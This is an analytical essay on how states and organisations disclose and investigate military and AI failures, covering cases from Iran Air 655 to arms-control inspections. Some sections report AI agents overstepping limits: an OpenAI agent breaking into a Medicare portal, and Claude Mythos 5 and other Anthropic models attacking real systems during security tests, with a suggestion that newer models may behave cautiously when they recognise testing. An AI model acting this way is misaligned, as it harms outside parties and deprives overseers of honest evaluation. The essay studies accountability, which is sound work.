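| The airliner was outside the commercial air corridor | It was inside the corridor, three or four miles from the centre line |
| It was descending towards the ship | It was climbing |
| It was flying at more than 500 miles per hour | It was flying at 400 to 475 miles per hour |
| It gave off the electronic signals of an F-14 | It sent a civilian code; the one military signal probably came from an aircraft on the ground |
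| The Vincennes was in international waters | The ship had entered Iranian waters in pursuit of gunboats |

Crowe hedged his judgement of the commanders, which he said rested on "the information currently available". He should instead have hedged the aircraft's course and speed, which he stated as plain facts even though they came from a crew that had just been in a battle.

The ship's data tapes forced the change. Officers delivered them by hand to a naval laboratory and kept a record of who held them. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, found a "direct contradiction" between the tapes and the ship's report on whether the airliner was climbing. He wrote this in his endorsement of Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

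On 19 August, the Pentagon released a 53-page unclassified version of the inquiry. It admitted mistakes but disciplined nobody, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, and Crowe argued that Iran bore the main responsibility. The Pentagon had removed the fact that the Vincennes was in Iranian waters. Crowe later admitted this in public, but the omission helped keep suspicion alive. In 1992, he angrily denied approving a cover-up, as Time's *Sailing The Sea of Lies* reported.

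American officials also struggled to address two audiences at once. ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), a collection of officials' recollections, includes an account by John Buche, who worked on the case at the State Department. He said the plan was to admit the mistake, express regret, offer compensation and avoid formal condemnation. But Vice President George H. W. Bush, who was running for president, discarded the department's draft speech for the United Nations Security Council, and his political writers wrote one aimed at American voters that attacked Iran's past conduct.

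In March 1989, the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization deplored the incident but did not condemn the United States, on the grounds that it resulted from errors. This is only modest evidence that other governments believed the American account, since, as Buche noted, Iran had few friends at the time and Moscow did not want to spoil its improving relations with Washington. Thirty years after the shootdown, Cox wrote that Iranians still considered it a deliberate act and a war crime.

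### Flight PS752

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian missile unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired missiles at bases in Iraq housing American forces, and its air defences expected retaliation. Iranian officials blamed a technical fault, and the head of the civil aviation authority called a missile strike scientifically impossible.

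Iran denied for three days that it had shot down Flight PS752. On 9 January, Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, said that several intelligence sources pointed to Iranian missiles, and video appeared of a missile hitting the aircraft. On 11 January, Iran's armed forces admitted that they had shot it down by mistake. They added that it had turned towards a sensitive military site, but its speed, altitude and course were normal, according to the Government of Canada's *Flight PS752* (2020).

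The Iranian general in charge of the missile force said that he had told his superiors on the first day, and that the aviation officials had not known. If so, those officials may have sincerely denied something the armed forces already knew. A civilian spokesperson can avoid this by not ruling out any cause until the military has answered.

Iran later said that the crew had failed to align their radar after moving it, so the airliner seemed to be approaching from the wrong direction, and that they took it for a hostile target and fired without permission. Canadian experts checked this account against classified intelligence and found much of it plausible. In the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Flight PS752* (2021), they concluded that the operator had probably misidentified the aircraft, and they knew of nothing that contradicted Iran's claim that he had fired without approval.

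Trudeau nevertheless called Iran's account "disingenuous, misleading and superficial" in the same report. In that account, Iran blamed a few junior people and defended the decision to keep the airspace open as the result of a sound risk assessment. Iran had also bulldozed the crash site before investigators arrived, and took more than six months to have the flight recorders read, although international procedure calls for reading them "without delay". The association of victims' families went further than the Canadian experts and called the shooting wilful murder, according to CJME, a Canadian radio station. The families did not believe the central claim from a state that had first lied to them, even though a hostile government's specialists accepted it.

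### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone strike on a white Toyota in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber from the local branch of Islamic State had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport, and US forces expected another attack.

Central Command announced that the strike had eliminated an imminent threat. It said large secondary explosions showed that the car had contained explosives. It also said it had no indications of civilian casualties but was still assessing the possibility. On 1 September, General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, called the attack a "righteous strike". He said that one of the dead was an Islamic State facilitator and that he did not know who the others were.

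Reporters worked that out in under two weeks. On 10 September, The New York Times and The Washington Post published investigations of the strike. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. Security-camera footage obtained by the Times showed him and his colleagues loading containers of water into the car, and weapons experts found no sign of a second large explosion. On 17 September, the head of Central Command, General Kenneth McKenzie, called the strike a tragic mistake and apologised.

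Ahmadi's relatives did not need persuading that the dead were civilians, since they had said so from the beginning. But they rejected what the military did next. In November, the Air Force's inspector general reported that the strike was an honest mistake that broke no law, and classified the full report. In December, the Pentagon said it would punish nobody. The founder of the aid organisation asked how the military could kill ten people and hold no one accountable.

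In January 2023, the Times published parts of an earlier military investigation, which it had obtained by suing. Analysts had reported within minutes that the strike might have killed civilians, and within three hours had assessed that at least three children were dead. Central Command may not have passed this on to everyone who spoke for it. But comparing Milley's words with those times makes it hard to accept that the first account was only a mistake.

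### Whether it helps to speak first

In all three cases, someone else's evidence or the state's own tapes overturned the official account. The alternative is to reveal a damaging fact before the other side does, which lawyers call stealing thunder. Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle tested it in two experiments in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (1993). In the first, 257 students followed a criminal trial. One version left out a damaging fact about the defendant, in another the prosecutor revealed it, and in a third the defence revealed it before the prosecutor did. In the second, 148 students heard a civil trial with a similar design. Both times, the fact did less harm when the side it hurt revealed it first, apparently because the students then found that side more credible.

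In later experiments, Mara Dolnik, Trevor Case and Kipling Williams found that the benefit of revealing damaging information first disappeared when the opposing lawyer told jurors that the disclosure was a tactic (*Stealing Thunder as a Courtroom Tactic Revisited*, 2003). State media in a rival country could easily say the same about a military's admission.

Researchers then turned to companies. Laura Arpan and Donnalyn Pompper, in *Stormy Weather* (2003), presented working and student journalists with an invented company crisis. Disclosing the crisis first made the spokesperson more credible to the journalists, but it also made them more interested in the story. An-Sofie Claeys and Verolien Cauberghe, in *Crisis Response and Crisis Timing Strategies* (2012), found that a company could protect its reputation with plain information if it broke the bad news itself, but also needed to apologise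 if others exposed it first.

These results probably apply better to an army's own citizens and allies, who mostly doubt its competence or candour, than to a rival. Nobody in the experiments suspected the company of planning the accident as an attack, and a state that did plan one would gladly be the first to call it an accident. The participants also had no history with the company, and history matters a great deal in wartime. Jason Lyall, Graeme Blair and Kosuke Imai surveyed 2,754 men in 204 Afghan villages for *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime* (2013). Men whom the NATO-led force had harmed supported it less and the Taliban more, but harm by the Taliban did not raise support for the foreign force. A foreign army that admits a failure may therefore get less credit for candour than a local one would.

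The company experiments also compare disclosing a failure first with having someone else expose it, whereas a government may hope that the failure never comes out. Suppose a government loses 3 units of trust if it discloses a failure and 8 if someone else exposes it. Disclosure then loses less trust on average only if the chance of exposure is above 3 in 8, or about 38%. In Kabul, where reporters could visit the street, the chance was far higher. For a near miss on a classified network it may be far lower, so governments will keep most of those quiet unless a rule requires them to report.

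### OpenAI's late notice to Australia

An organisation can lose the chance to disclose a failure first while it prepares a better account, as a recent civilian case shows. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

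OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), but the company did not notify the government until 10 September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reported OpenAI's explanation that it had wanted to give a detailed account once its investigation was complete. OpenAI sent the notice to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They opened the notice almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard of it nine days after OpenAI sent it. By then, government staff were worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

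Australians first learned of the failure from its victim, when the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced it at the United Nations on 23 September. He said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). A week later, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

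OpenAI's relations with the government survived the delay. After the apology, Albanese said OpenAI had been constructive and open since the breach became public, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). But Australia wanted investment from American AI companies and had no reason to think the breach was an attack. A military rival that discovered a twelve-week silence would be much less forgiving.

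A better notice would have gone to a named security official in August, with a phone call to confirm that someone had read it. The company and the government could then have agreed on a time to announce the breach together, with a deadline so that neither could postpone it indefinitely.

### What to say first

A first public statement should begin with what happened and who was hurt, then say whose forces did it, what nobody knows yet, what the government has already done and when it will speak again. For the cargo plane, it might read:

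> At 09:12 today, one of our air-defence batteries shot down a civilian cargo plane near our northern border. Four people were on board, and rescuers have found no survivors. We are sorry. We have spoken to the neighbouring government. The battery uses an AI system to classify aircraft. The air force approved that system in March, and one of our officers commanded the battery. We do not know why it fired. We have acted to protect civilian flights and given the details to air traffic controllers. We will speak again at 18:00, even if we have nothing new to report.

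Reporters will want more than this. Phyllis Oakley, a State Department spokesperson in 1988, recalled taking their questions about Flight 655 with only two sentences of guidance, which amounted to saying the department did not know what had happened. She could still express regret and sympathy. Her answers must have frustrated the reporters, but they contained far less to retract than Crowe's did.

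The statement names no cause, because even a well-informed guess can be partly wrong. The tapes showed that the sensors of the Vincennes's Aegis system were not at fault, but Crowe still recommended changes to its displays because the large screens in front of the captain did not show an aircraft's altitude. Anyone who had blamed only the machine or only the crew on the first day would have missed part of the explanation.

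It also makes no claim about how the cargo plane was flying. In all three military cases, officials wrongly accused the victims. They said that one airliner was diving at a warship, that another had turned towards a military site, and that a car was full of explosives. Officials easily make such claims because the people who fired believed something similar. But a false accusation makes the later correction much worse, since the state then has to apologise for it as well as for the deaths.

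Saying "the AI made a mistake" would leave out the people who bought the system, approved it and decided where to use it. Iran did something similar after PS752 when it blamed a missile crew and defended the decision to keep the airspace open. The sentence about the air force's approval in March shows the public that a person made that choice, while leaving open whether it was a bad one.

Governments often end a first statement by promising to investigate fully and share the findings. After the Kabul drone strike, the public got a summary of a classified report and learned more only after a newspaper sued. A government is safer promising only what it knows it can publish, such as a timeline, the number of dead and the name of the office that approved the system. It can also say what it will withhold, such as a radar's range, and who will check that it withholds nothing else.

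## Choosing who investigates

A government that promises to explain a failure has to decide who will investigate it. The investigators need access to the logs and the people involved, the skill to understand the evidence, and enough independence to reach a conclusion the government dislikes.

Independence matters because a finding is weak evidence if the investigators would have reached it whatever had happened. Suppose a recipient thinks an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. If an army's own inquiry would report an accident after 95% of accidents and 80% of attacks, that finding raises the recipient's estimate that it was an accident from 50% to only 54%. If a mixed team with good access would report an accident after 80% of accidents and 10% of attacks, the same finding raises the estimate to 89%.

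| Investigator | Access | Expertise | Independence | Who is likely to accept the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The armed force itself | Full and immediate | Knows the weapon and the mission | Low, since it judges its own officers | Its own commanders, and allies who saw the evidence |
| Another domestic body, such as an auditor or a judge | Broad, if its members have security clearance | Often has to borrow specialists | Higher, but it belongs to the same state | Legislators and the public at home |
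| A group of allies | Whatever the host agrees to share | Wide | Moderate, since allies share the host's interests | Allied governments |
| A joint team with the affected rival | Narrow, since each side protects its secrets | Combines both sides' data | Each side checks the other | The rival, if its own experts sign |
| An international organisation | Only what states hand over | Good in its own field, but no such body specialises in military AI | Usually the highest | Countries with no stake in the event |

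### The Patriot and the Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing its crew of two. The Patriot's software predated today's AI, but it failed in a way that an AI system could. Its computer matched the descending Tornado to the flight profile of an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired.

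Britain published its findings in May 2004 in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*. A Royal Air Force board of inquiry had worked in parallel with US Army investigators. It had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses. The board said it could not have formed such an accurate picture without the US Army's help.

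The board named eight contributory factors. The Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered weapons from all over the world, and the board thought they should have been tailored to the known Iraqi threat. The Army had trained crews to react quickly and trust the system. This battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew knew little about other aircraft in the area. The board also criticised its own side, which makes its criticism of the Americans easier to believe. It concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display, and that British instructions for flying without IFF were misleading.

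The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, published an American account eight months later. It examined the Patriot's performance throughout the war and judged the system a substantial success against Iraqi missiles. The full report is classified, and the public summary has about three pages of findings, which cover the Tornado and two other friendly-fire incidents together without explaining any of them separately. The panel said there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. It found that the Patriot's operating procedure was "largely automatic" and that its crews had learned to trust the software, and it recommended more human control. It also noted that coalition aircraft had flown some 41,000 missions while the Patriots had engaged nine enemy missiles, so even a very rare error could kill friendly aircrews.

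Both inquiries criticised the trust that crews placed in the software, although the two governments had different interests. Only the British account explains why the computer took this aircraft for a missile. The Americans had a good reason to keep the computer's classification criteria secret, because an enemy could exploit them, but the British board reported that the criteria were too broad without publishing them. A state could describe a fault in an AI classifier in the same way.

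These inquiries were easier than an inquiry into an incident between rivals would be. Few people had reason to suspect the United States of shooting down an ally on purpose, so the investigators could explain how the mistake happened without having to prove that it was a mistake.

British access to American evidence was also uneven. According to the *Twenty-First Report* of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee (2007), the Tornado inquiry took 12 months against a target of 14 weeks, partly because it was difficult to get American technical data in a format that British systems could read. In the same war, an American A-10 attack aircraft killed a British soldier. After the British board investigating the death had finished, Britain took another 20 months to publish its report because officials were trying to persuade Washington to declassify the American one. Washington released a heavily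 redacted version. Allies who use each other's AI systems could avoid some of these problems by agreeing beforehand on log formats and on what each will declassify.

### A second opinion at home

The Defense Science Board's task force was outside the Patriot crews' chain of command, but it was close to the defence industry. Its members included people from the contractors General Dynamics and SAIC, and it heard a briefing from Raytheon, which makes the Patriot. The members probably understood the system better than a panel of judges would have, though a bereaved family might still prefer the judges.

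On 2 June 1994, an RAF Chinook helicopter flew into a hillside on the Mull of Kintyre in Scotland, killing all 29 people on board. The board of inquiry could not determine the cause, but two senior officers who reviewed its work found both pilots grossly negligent. The pilots' families rejected this finding, partly because military test engineers had doubted the helicopter's new engine-control software. In 2011, a retired judge, Lord Philip, and three senior politicians reviewed the case. They concluded that the evidence was too weak to support so serious a charge, though they did not establish the cause of the crash. The government set the finding aside on their recommendation.

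The correction took 17 years because the government appointed the review only after a long campaign. A law could instead require an outside body to investigate every military AI failure that kills someone. A foreign rival may still see that body as part of the government it investigates. The body will be more persuasive if it has embarrassed that government before, as the Government Accountability Office did with its audit of the Pentagon's AI oversight.

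### The Cheonan

Foreign experts can make an investigation more independent, but their nationalities matter. On 26 March 2010, the South Korean warship Cheonan broke in two and sank near the disputed sea border with North Korea, killing 46 sailors. South Korea assembled about 50 of its own experts and 24 from the United States, Britain, Australia and Sweden. On 20 May, they concluded that a North Korean torpedo had sunk the ship. South Korea was accusing another state rather than admitting a failure, but it similarly had to persuade governments that did not want to believe it.

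The physical evidence was unusually good. Salvage crews had raised the wreck, and five days before the announcement a trawler had brought up torpedo parts that matched drawings in a North Korean export brochure. North Korea denied responsibility and offered to send its own inspectors, but South Korea refused. China declined an invitation to send experts. Russian naval specialists came for about a week, but Moscow never published their findings. According to a version leaked to the South Korean newspaper Hankyoreh, they thought a mine was a more likely cause. In July, the United Nations Security Council condemned the attack without saying who had carried it out, and took note of North Korea's denial.

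Three of the four foreign teams came from the United States and its close allies. Sweden, which was not then in any military alliance, endorsed only the parts of the report its experts had worked on. A separate intelligence group linked the torpedo to North Korea. It had no Swedish members, so this part of the inquiry was less international than the work on how the ship sank.

A broader team might not have changed any government's public position. China wanted to avoid a crisis around North Korea, and a government can question a finding in public while believing it in private. Doubts inside South Korea are harder to attribute to diplomacy. In a Seoul National University survey that year, only about a third of respondents said they trusted the findings. The defence ministry had given several different times for the explosion and kept some military records secret, and including foreign experts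 did not make up for that.

### The hidden flight recorders

On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which had strayed over Soviet territory on its way from Alaska to Seoul. All 269 people on board died. Soviet officials first denied knowing what had happened to the airliner, then admitted shooting it down and said it had been spying. The United Nations' International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) investigated that year without the flight recorders. It thought the crew had probably made a navigation error but could not prove it.

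Soviet divers had recovered both flight recorders within about two months of the crash, but the Soviet government hid them. Soviet documents made public in 1992 show that the defence minister and the head of the KGB advised against handing them over because Western governments could use the recordings to support their own account of the crash. ICAO's investigators were independent and skilled, but they could do little to make up for the missing recorders.

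The new Russian government released the evidence a decade later. The Moscow Times reported that President Boris Yeltsin gave files on the case to South Korean and American representatives and said he regretted that "our country did not tell the truth about what happened". Russia delivered the recorder tapes in January 1993, according to ICAO's *Summary of Findings and Conclusions*. It also handed over original radar plots, 93 photographs of wreckage and belongings, and an underwater video, according to an interim ICAO report (1993). The United States and Japan supplied recordings from their air traffic controllers.

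ICAO reopened the inquiry with only six people, two of them part-time. Russia, the United States, South Korea and Japan took part as observers. France agreed to help read the recorders, and the investigators examined the tapes to confirm they were authentic. At South Korea's suggestion, the team recreated the flight in a simulator in Seoul. ICAO noted that six governments, including Russia and the United States, had contributed money or help.

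The investigators concluded that the autopilot had held a constant heading instead of following the navigation system, and that the crew had not noticed for more than five hours. They also found that Soviet commanders had assumed the aircraft was an American reconnaissance plane without doing everything they could to identify it. The same organisation had led the 1983 inquiry, so the main difference was the evidence. The observers also helped, because each government could see how the team treated material from the others.

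The release was easier for Yeltsin than it would have been for the Soviet leaders, because it embarrassed a government that no longer existed. But it came too late to end public doubts about the flight. A commentator in the South China Morning Post complained that Western media had barely covered the 1993 findings, and conspiracy theories survived.

ICAO still depends on others for information. In May 2021, Belarus diverted a Ryanair flight to Minsk over a supposed bomb threat and arrested a dissident journalist on board. According to ICAO's *Fact Finding Investigation Report*, the investigators relied solely on information from countries and could not at first determine who was behind the threat. After an air traffic controller who had handled the flight left Belarus and gave evidence, they concluded that the threat was deliberately false and that senior Belarusian officials had ordered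 its use. An international inquiry into a military AI failure might likewise depend on an analyst or engineer who is willing to talk, so it should be able to protect such witnesses.

### Experts who saw only what officials showed them

In April 1979, an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but American intelligence agencies suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city.

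In 1988, Soviet doctors presented their account to American scientists in the United States, with photographs from autopsies. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had followed the case for years, and several others found the account plausible. These scientists were independent and knew the subject well, but Soviet officials had chosen what they saw. The account was false, but it was difficult for any expert to refute from a lecture because it was made up mostly of true facts, such as that eating infected meat can cause fatal anthrax.

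Yeltsin said in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson led a team to the city that year and the next to investigate independently. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers used a list of the dead, gravestones and interviews with families to work out where the victims had been. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden their notes and tissue samples, which showed that victims had inhaled the bacteria.

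The team's paper, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), reported that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military site. Farther along the same line, livestock had died in villages up to about 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April, shortly before people began to fall ill. Contaminated meat would not have produced this pattern.

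The researchers reached this conclusion without entering the military laboratory, using evidence that officials had not selected, much of it outside the state's control. Investigators of an AI failure can look for similar evidence. For example, commercial ship-tracking data, satellite images and other countries' radar could show whether aircraft turned back when a government says they did. If a government invites foreign scientists to study its logs, the scientists should choose which days and systems to examine.

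### Investigating together with the rival

A joint team could give the affected rival a finding that its own experts helped write. States rarely accept joint investigations, and India refused Pakistan's request for one after the 2022 missile accident. The disclosing state fears that the rival's experts will use the inquiry to study the weapon, and the rival may fear that its experts will have to sign a finding that clears the other side.

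A narrower joint inquiry could examine only the event. After a drone crossed a border, for example, both states could compare radar tracks, radio recordings and clocks, while the disclosing state studied the software by itself. If the two sets of tracks agreed, neither state could easily change its account of the flight later. The tracks might show that the drone had flown past a valuable target without slowing down or turning towards it, although they would not reveal why it strayed.

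The Chinese ship case would suit this method because neither government has all the evidence. Washington has, or should have, a record of the chatbot's false answer, and Beijing can ask the shipping company what the vessel carried. Together, the two records would show that the answer was wrong. China might lie about the cargo, so the team should also ask the port that unloaded it.

Joint teams can also deadlock. Civil aviation partly addresses this by letting a state that took part in a crash inquiry have its disagreements attached to the final report. Rivals could likewise publish the facts they agree on and explain separately what each thinks those facts mean. Readers would learn more from that than from a compromise vague enough for both sides to sign.

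### Two reports on one test

A tester and a developer published separate accounts of the same AI failure in October 2026. That July, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring the hacking skills of several models when one of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, tried to attack real people and organisations outside the test. UK AISI found no evidence that the attempts caused harm.

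UK AISI disclosed the failure on 4 August, a week after discovering it. In its *Incident Report*, it admitted that its own choices, such as giving the models open internet access, had partly enabled the behaviour. Security expert Bruce Schneier responded by calling the institute "a good group", according to Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One expert's approval is only slight evidence that the admission helped the institute's reputation.

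On 23 October, UK AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), and Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute's researchers had recreated the test in simulation and questioned the model about what it was allowed to do. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) explained in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the researchers found similar behaviour in other companies' models. Anthropic studied the records of the original runs in which its model had overstepped.

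Anthropic and UK AISI both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they compared and that newer models did much better. They disagreed about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic suggested that better training may have helped, while UK AISI could not rule out that the newer models were behaving cautiously because they recognised that they were being tested.

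Anthropic has a commercial reason to prefer its explanation, since it sells the newer models. UK AISI had a reason to blame the model rather than its own test. Because they published separately, readers can see the disagreement, which a joint report might have hidden, and compare each conclusion with the interests of the organisation that reached it.

The points on which UK AISI and Anthropic agreed are more credible, but they aren't two fully independent confirmations, because the two organisations studied the same episode and work closely together. If two investigators would each wrongly clear a guilty party one time in five, and their errors are independent, both will do so only one time in 25. But if both rely on the same falsified log, they may still both be wrong one time in five. Neither UK AISI nor Anthropic had to persuade a hostile government. UK AISI also planned a review by the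 safety organisation METR, which had no part in the test.

An armed force and the supplier of its AI system could publish in the same way, on the same day and from the same sealed logs, without first agreeing on the cause.

### The supplier as a witness

The company that supplied a military model often knows things no one else does. It can tell investigators whether they are re-running the model that failed, how it trained that model, and whether other customers have reported the same error. Its staff may also have seen the failure happen. The Register (2004) quoted an account from the Iraq war in which a Raytheon technical representative burst through a door shouting "Don't shoot!"

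But a supplier may know little about the military event. If its model runs on a classified network, the armed force may hold all the logs, and the supplier may not know what users asked the model. Investigators therefore need to find out early which records each party holds. In the Chinese ship case, outsiders do not know whether the chatbot had a commercial supplier.

The supplier also has a large stake in the finding. If investigators blame the model, the supplier may lose contracts and face lawsuits, so it has reason to blame the operator. It depends on the ministry for future work, which may discourage it from contradicting the official account. A supplier that accepts blame is more believable, unless the ministry is quietly rewarding it. A foreign rival will probably give little weight to a domestic supplier that backs the official account and much more to one that contradicts it.

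Even a supplier that wants to be candid can make mistakes. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during other security tests. It said the models had apparently believed their targets were part of a simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model said. Its first search had also missed some records. It noticed them while gathering material for METR, and they revealed a fourth incident. Preparing evidence for an outsider can therefore improve a company's own inquiry.

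METR's work with Anthropic shows how much the terms of access matter. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR staff saw only a company risk report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, which states that it redacted nothing. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), METR had much greater access but could not publish most of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. For the incidents in the security tests, Anthropic agreed to let its employees share confidential information with METR.

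An armed force would have even more to redact, so its investigators should have at least the same right to say that evidence is missing and how much it mattered. The supplier should give evidence but not help decide the finding, and engineers who did not build the model should repeat its technical tests.

Secrecy rules could still silence the company's staff. Engineers with security clearance may risk prosecution for describing a classified failure, and those without it may risk a lawsuit for revealing trade secrets. A procurement contract can partly address this by requiring the supplier to keep every version of the model that the armed force has used, and by allowing its staff to speak to named investigators with clearance. It can also forbid the ministry from punishing the company for giving truthful evidence. The two sides should agree on these terms when they sign the contract, because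 after a failure each will have a better idea of what the engineers might say.

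## Letting rivals inspect: what arms control shows

A state that admits a failure can also let a rival's inspectors check the evidence. Military rivals refused on-site inspections for most of the Cold War, because an inspector who can see whether a base holds banned weapons can also see how to attack it. They began to accept inspections in the second half of the 1980s, once negotiators found ways to let inspectors answer a specific question without revealing most other secrets.

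### How much a state can safely show

Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that an arms control deal has to meet two requirements. Inspectors must see enough that they would probably catch a cheat, but not so much that their government would rather use what they learn to attack, or to arm against the host's weaknesses, than keep the deal. If catching a cheat takes more access than the host can safely give, there will be no deal, even though both sides would be better off with one.

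A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows how the requirements can clash. Suppose a secret weapons programme costs a state 1 a year and has a 10% chance each year of producing a weapon worth 50. The expected gain from cheating is 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4. The deal gives the state benefits worth 10, such as sanctions relief, but the state loses them if the weapon appears or inspectors find the unfinished programme. If inspectors have a chance *p* of finding it, the expected loss is 10 × (0.1 + 0.9*p*), or 1 + 9*p*. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once *p* reaches one third.

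Suppose that inspections good enough to find the programme more than half the time would also reveal how to destroy the state's air defences. Inspections with *p* between a third and a half would still suit both sides. But if the weapon were worth 80, *p* would have to be at least two thirds, which the state could not safely allow.

Coe and Vaynman use this trade-off to explain why Iraq obstructed inspectors after it had suspended its weapons programmes. The Iraqi office that had hidden the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, and the inspectors wanted to enter the palaces where he lived. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed spies in earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. A rival could make the same mistake about a state that refuses to open the files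 of a failed AI system.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspectors, because spies could easily watch a shipyard build one. They failed to limit armies and air forces, which were harder to count from outside. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", meaning how few supplies it had.

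Some of the evidence in an AI failure report is more sensitive than the rest. A rival can often check the movements of ships and aircraft with its own radar, so a state reveals little by describing them. The log of a single decision is more sensitive. In the Chinese ship case, it would show which signals American intelligence had intercepted. The model itself, the databases it searches and its list of other targets are the most dangerous to disclose, because they hold many secrets unrelated to the failure. A state can start with the least sensitive evidence and disclose more only as far as the rival's question requires.

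Past arrangements gave outsiders very different amounts of access.

| Arrangement | What others could check | What that could show | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm Document, 1986 | Troops and tanks in the field | Whether an exercise matched its announcement | What the commanders intended |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | Declared missiles, their destruction and one factory gate on each side | That the declared missiles were gone | Whether others existed elsewhere |
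| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Declared sites and, on request, any other site | That declared stocks were gone | Sites that nobody declared or asked to see |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Only what members chose to declare | What a member was willing to say | Whether it was true |
| Black Sea experiment, 1989 | One missile launcher on one ship | That it held a nuclear warhead | Whether other ships carried shielded warheads |

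### Inspections that no state could refuse

In September 1986, 35 states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, adopted confidence-building measures in Stockholm. They agreed to announce large military exercises in Europe 42 days ahead and to let others inspect on the ground or from the air "with no right of refusal", according to the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference* (1986). The Soviet Union had signalled only that summer that it would accept inspection. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* reported that the Soviet Union had never before given foreigners an automatic right to inspect conventional forces deep inside its territory.

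The inspection procedure in the CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986) gave the host state little opportunity to stall. A state that doubted another's compliance had to give its reasons, but the host could not delay the visit by disputing them. The host had to reply within 24 hours of the request and admit up to four inspectors within 36 hours of it. The inspectors had 48 hours in the area, and the inspecting state had to send its report to every participating state.

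The host also had protections. It could refuse more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same state. It could keep inspectors out of sensitive sites, ships, vehicles and aircraft, but had to keep the closed areas small and could not use them to hide an exercise. In August 1988, four West German officers spent three days inspecting Soviet and East German troops in East Germany, according to *FRG Inspectors Complete Work* (1988), a report by the East German news agency ADN.

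Such a visit could show how many troops were in the field, but not why they were there. It also depended on the host's cooperation. In February 2022, Ukraine used the successor to the Stockholm rules to ask Russia to explain why it had troops near the border. Russia did not answer, and invaded less than two weeks later.

This kind of inspection suits some AI failures better than examining the software would. If a state says its armed drone crossed a border by accident, the neighbour could ask to inspect the drone's base and the units around it within 36 hours. The inspectors could look for preparations for an attack without needing to see any code.

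### Counting missiles and watching a factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Many of these missiles were on mobile launchers, which satellites could not reliably track, so each side needed inspectors on the other's territory.

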